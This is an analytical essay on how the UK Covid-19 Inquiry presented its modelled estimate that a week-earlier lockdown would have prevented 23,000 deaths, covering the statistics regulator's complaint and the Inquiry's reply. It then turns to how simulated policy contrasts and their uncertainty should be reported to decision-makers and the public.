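The article's rounded numbers, 48,600 and 25,600, differ by 23,000, or 47% of the larger figure, which is one point below the Inquiry's percentage. If we treat 48,600 as exact, the interval implies that an earlier lockdown would have prevented between 10,200 and 32,700 deaths, or 21% to 67%. This range is rough, because a proper interval for the difference would compare the two runs for each set of parameter values. Even so, it is far wider than a reader would guess from "established".

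The estimate had also changed between versions. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, December 2020) estimated a fall from 36,700 to 15,700 deaths. The number of deaths prevented was similar, at 21,000, but the percentage reduction differed, at 57%.

### What the simulation took for granted

The fitted transmission rate reflects everything that slowed the virus in the second half of March, including orders, official advice and people's own alarm. Moving the whole fall in transmission a week earlier assumes people would have been just as careful then, when far fewer had died. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about that assumption. Flaxman and colleagues' estimate for Europe had a similar weakness.

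In the closure example, suppose the ministry asks what would have happened if its order had begun a week earlier. Infections had been growing at 0.20 a day until the order and then fell at 0.05 a day. Over the three weeks from the earlier date, the country actually had about 13,800 infections. In model A, where the order caused the whole slowdown, the earlier order starts the decline a week sooner, and there are about 3,200 infections. In model B, the order still lowers the daily growth rate by 0.10, and does so a week sooner, but people's own caution arrives when it did before, and there are about 7,500. The earlier order prevents 77% of infections in model A and 46% in model B, although both models fit the records.

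The estimate of 23,000 deaths prevented also covers only the period up to 1 July. Knock and colleagues noted that an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier, because fewer people would have been immune. An earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented a quite different number of deaths over the whole pandemic.

### The regulator's letter and the reply

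Humpherson wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. He said he was not questioning its conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdowns, but he made two complaints about presentation. The first was that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public.

The second concerned what the model had compared. The Inquiry had described the 23,000 as the effect of bringing the mandatory lockdown forward by a week, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the simulation had also brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March. In the simulation, official advice began on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March. Under the policy the Inquiry described, nothing would have happened until 16 March, so the virus would have spread unchecked for another week. That policy would presumably have prevented fewer deaths in the same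 model, though Humpherson gave no figure for it.

Part of the blame lies with the modellers, because, as Humpherson acknowledged, the article didn't explicitly set out the comparison.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry replied in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). Its secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was "too definitive" but pointed out that the main body of the report had used more careful language. He conceded much less on the second complaint, writing that the article had not made clear that voluntary measures were involved and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". But the confirmation does change which policy the 23,000 figure applies to, however uncertain that figure is.

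Connah promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries and said that the Inquiry would publish his letter beside the report, but he did not promise to reword the sentence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page now has a note about the exchange. In August 2026, the Inquiry's separate short summary, *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, still had the wording used before the letters, "Modelling shows" followed by the 23,000 figure without an interval. Anyone who reads only that summary will not learn of the correction.

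### How the claim grew

The Inquiry's documents describe the same simulation with quite different degrees of confidence. Hallett worded it differently again in her statement on the day of publication (Hallett, *Module 2 Report*).

| Source | Wording about an earlier lockdown |
|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | It "could have reduced" deaths |
| Inquiry, main report | It is "estimated" that it "could have" reduced deaths |
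| Hallett, spoken statement | "The evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry, short summary | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| Inquiry, executive summary | "Modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |

The shortest documents had the most readers and some of the strongest verbs, and newspapers and broadcasters then chose verbs of their own. The headline of RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) stated the simulated contrast as a fact about the past, although the article began with deaths that "could have been prevented". NDTV reported that the delay led to 23,000 excess deaths. Paul's *UK Covid inquiry*, a list of key numbers in the Irish Times, kept the hedge "may have saved". The Observer's *Unmasked* (2025) reported that 23,000 people had died in the UK after catching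 the virus in the first wave, which confuses the deaths a model estimated were avoidable with the deaths that occurred. It later called the exact number of avoidable deaths "unknowable".

### The critics and the Inquiry's defence

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled history, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They also objected that the 23,000 figure combined the effects of legal and voluntary measures. The regulator's letter largely supports both points. The further complaint that the work was not peer reviewed is wrong, because the journal *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

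Another critic, writing in UnHerd (2025), accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Some published work does question the effect of lockdown, such as Wood and colleagues' disputed argument that infections peaked too early for lockdown to have reversed the wave. Presenting this account beside the Imperial one would have given readers a better idea of how reliable the 23,000 estimate was.

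The Inquiry's defence is that its finding never depended on one model. Connah quoted Hallett's conclusion that there was a consensus in the evidence for locking down a week earlier, and described the model's output as an illustration. This is a reasonable defence of the finding about timing. When infections are doubling every few days, an effective measure prevents more of them the sooner it starts, and officials can know this without knowing how many deaths it would prevent. It is a weaker defence of the estimated number of deaths. A consensus that ministers acted too late is not evidence that the delay caused 23,000 deaths rather than 10,000, and if witnesses had formed their views partly from similar models, their agreement adds little to what the models already implied.

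The Inquiry also concluded that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Assessing this requires knowing how much of the slowdown in March came from the advice of 16 March and how much from the order a week later. A simulation that moves both together can't separate their effects.

### What a report should contain

The Inquiry's difficulties suggest what a decision-maker should find in any report of a simulated contrast:

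1. The name of the model and both policy rules, with dates. "Advice on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March, compared with advice on 16 March and lockdown on 23 March" would have prevented the error that Humpherson found.
2. Any effect of past measures that the analysts assumed and did not estimate. If the model credits a policy with everything that changed at the same time, the report should say so next to the result.
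3. The contrast under at least one rival assumption that fits the records about as well.
4. What the interval covers and which of the other sources of uncertainty it omits.
5. The period that the result covers and whether the effect might reverse later.

Here is a bad report of the closure order, in the style of the executive summary:

> Modelling has established that the order prevented 67,155 infections (range 59,900 to 75,200). Issuing it again would have the same effect.

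The subtraction is right and the range is correct for model A. But the report doesn't name the model or explain that the whole result depends on attributing the entire slowdown to the order. The range allows only for error in the growth rate before the order. The five-figure precision makes the result look like a measurement. The second sentence also assumes that people will behave next time as they did last time.

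A better report could go like this:

> The closure order may have prevented about 10,000 infections in its first two weeks, or about 67,000, depending on how careful people would have been without it. We ran two epidemic models with and without the order, and both reproduce the recorded infections equally well. In model A, we assumed that the order caused the whole slowdown, which gives 67,000 infections prevented (60,000 to 75,000). In model B, we assumed that people's own caution caused three-fifths of the slowdown and would have come anyway, which gives 10,000 (9,000 to 12,000). We did not estimate these shares. If caution caused all of the slowdown, the order prevented nothing. The ranges allow only for error in the growth rate before the order, and not for a late start, weaker compliance or a change in how people respond next time. If ministers think two weeks of closure does as much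 harm as 5,000 infections, the same order is worth issuing in a similar outbreak provided that it caused at least a quarter of the last slowdown. If they think it does as much harm as 30,000 infections, the order must have caused nearly three-quarters. A survey of regions that had no order would help to show how much of the slowdown it caused.

This takes about a minute to read. The first sentence contains the condition and both numbers, so a journalist can't quote the larger figure from it without leaving out half the sentence. The last paragraph turns the uncertainty into a question that officials can investigate.

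### Verbs that match the claim

People can use a simulated contrast, such as the ministry's 12,000 fewer deaths, to make three different claims, and each needs its own wording. "In this model, deaths fall by 12,000" is safe for any contrast. A structural claim needs the condition "if people respond as the model assumes". The causal claim, "the policy reduced deaths by 12,000", needs evidence from the real population. "Modelling shows" is a poor choice because it is accurate for the claim about the model, but most readers will take it as the causal claim.

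Softer verbs help only a little. In *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017), people in four experiments rated or ranked headlines by how strongly one thing seemed to cause another. They distinguished "makes" from "can make", and both from a weaker group that included "might cause" and "associated with". They did not consistently distinguish between phrases within the weaker group, although a possible cause and a correlation are different claims. Readers therefore probably take "may have saved 23,000 lives" as a weaker claim than "saved 23,000 lives", but the softer wording doesn't show them that the number depends on an assumption about how people would have behaved.

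### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often worry that reporting a range will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments, one on the BBC News website, and 5,780 participants in total. People read figures on subjects such as immigration or global warming, some with a stated uncertainty and some without. Those who saw the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of a numerical range.

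Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with Covid-19 statistics, which were more politically charged. In their international survey experiment with 10,519 people, giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure slightly or not at all, and did not change trust in the source. Saying that uncertainty existed without indicating how much could reduce trust in both. For a report on the closure, this favours writing "60,000 to 75,000" over "these figures are subject to uncertainty".

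Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, concluded that numerical error ranges had neutral or positive effects in the experiments reviewed, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. Showing models A and B side by side may therefore reduce trust more than showing either model's range alone. It is unclear how far this applies when one team presents both models and explains why they differ, because readers may not see the difference as a disagreement among experts.

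Hiding the disagreement can also do harm later. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on Covid-19 science with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections lowered trust in some contexts. Playing it down could raise support in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science. A ministry that publishes only model A's 67,000 and must later replace it with 10,000 risks the same result.

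In all of these studies, people read short texts and answered questions. Trust is also only a means here, and people who become less sure of an uncertain number after seeing a range are responding correctly.

### The objection that caveats paralyse or disappear

A page of caveats may be no help to a minister with an hour to decide, but information about uncertainty can help if it bears on the choice. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions, and trusted the forecasts more, than those who saw only a single predicted temperature. The task was much simpler than deciding whether to close schools, because participants faced the same decision repeatedly and soon learned the outcome.

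A list of caveats paralyses decision-makers when it doesn't show whether any could change the decision. The better report avoids this because ministers can see from its last paragraph when the disagreement between the models matters. An analyst can shorten the list by moving to an appendix any doubts that don't affect how the options rank.

The other half of the objection is that somebody will cut the caveats anyway. The Inquiry case seems to confirm this, but its summaries had already omitted the caveats before any journalist wrote a headline. This is common. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases from leading British universities and found that a third made stronger causal claims than the research supported. When a press release exaggerated in this way,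 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

Such a correlation might arise because some topics invite exaggeration from everyone. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the link directly in a later trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. They worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to receive more cautious wording, explicit caveats, both or neither. Cautious wording did not reduce coverage, as 55% of releases got into the news whether or not they were assigned it. The assignment itself barely changed the headlines, partly because press offices in the comparison group became more cautious on their own. When the researchers instead compared releases by the wording they actually used, only 20% of news stories carried a caveat if the release had one, and none did if it had not.

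For this reason, it is safer to state the condition in the same sentence as the number than to rely on a separate caveat. Someone short of space might drop a "limitations" paragraph without intending to mislead, but they would have to decide to mislead to shorten "about 10,000 or about 67,000, depending on how careful people would have been".

### Standards for documenting models

Any short report should be backed by a full record that lets other analysts check it. Several fields have agreed on what that record should contain. For agent-based models, the usual format is the ODD protocol (overview, design concepts, details), which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006 and have since revised. It sets out a model's purpose, its agents, the order of events and the starting conditions, so that someone else could rebuild the model. A companion format, TRACE, records how the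 modellers tested it.

Several checklists cover how to report results. GATHER (2016) has 18 items for published estimates of health statistics, and CHEERS 2022 has 28 for economic evaluations of health care, including a description of the strategies compared. EPIFORGE 2020 has 19 for research that predicts epidemics, including a non-technical summary that explains the uncertainty. The British Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015) covers how government should check analysis and explain its limits to the people who commission it.

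A model can meet most of these standards and still leave its reader unsure what a contrast means. Someone who rebuilds the model from its documentation can learn what the code does without learning how much of a past slowdown it attributes to policy. EPIFORGE covers predictions of what will happen, whereas the ministry wants to know how two possible futures would differ.

The closest existing guidance for reporting a simulated contrast is TARGET (2025), a checklist for observational studies that imitate a randomised trial. Researchers using it specify the treatment strategies, the causal contrast and the assumptions needed to identify that contrast. Murray, Marshall and Buchanan had already proposed designing agent-based simulations in the same way. Reporting the simulated earlier lockdown this way would have meant stating that the simulation also moved the advice of 16 March earlier, and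 that the simulated public became cautious a week sooner.

Documentation still can't prevent errors by a summary writer who hasn't read it. Humpherson's office found the mismatch by asking Ferguson what the model had compared, and anyone summarising a simulation can ask the modellers the same question before publishing.
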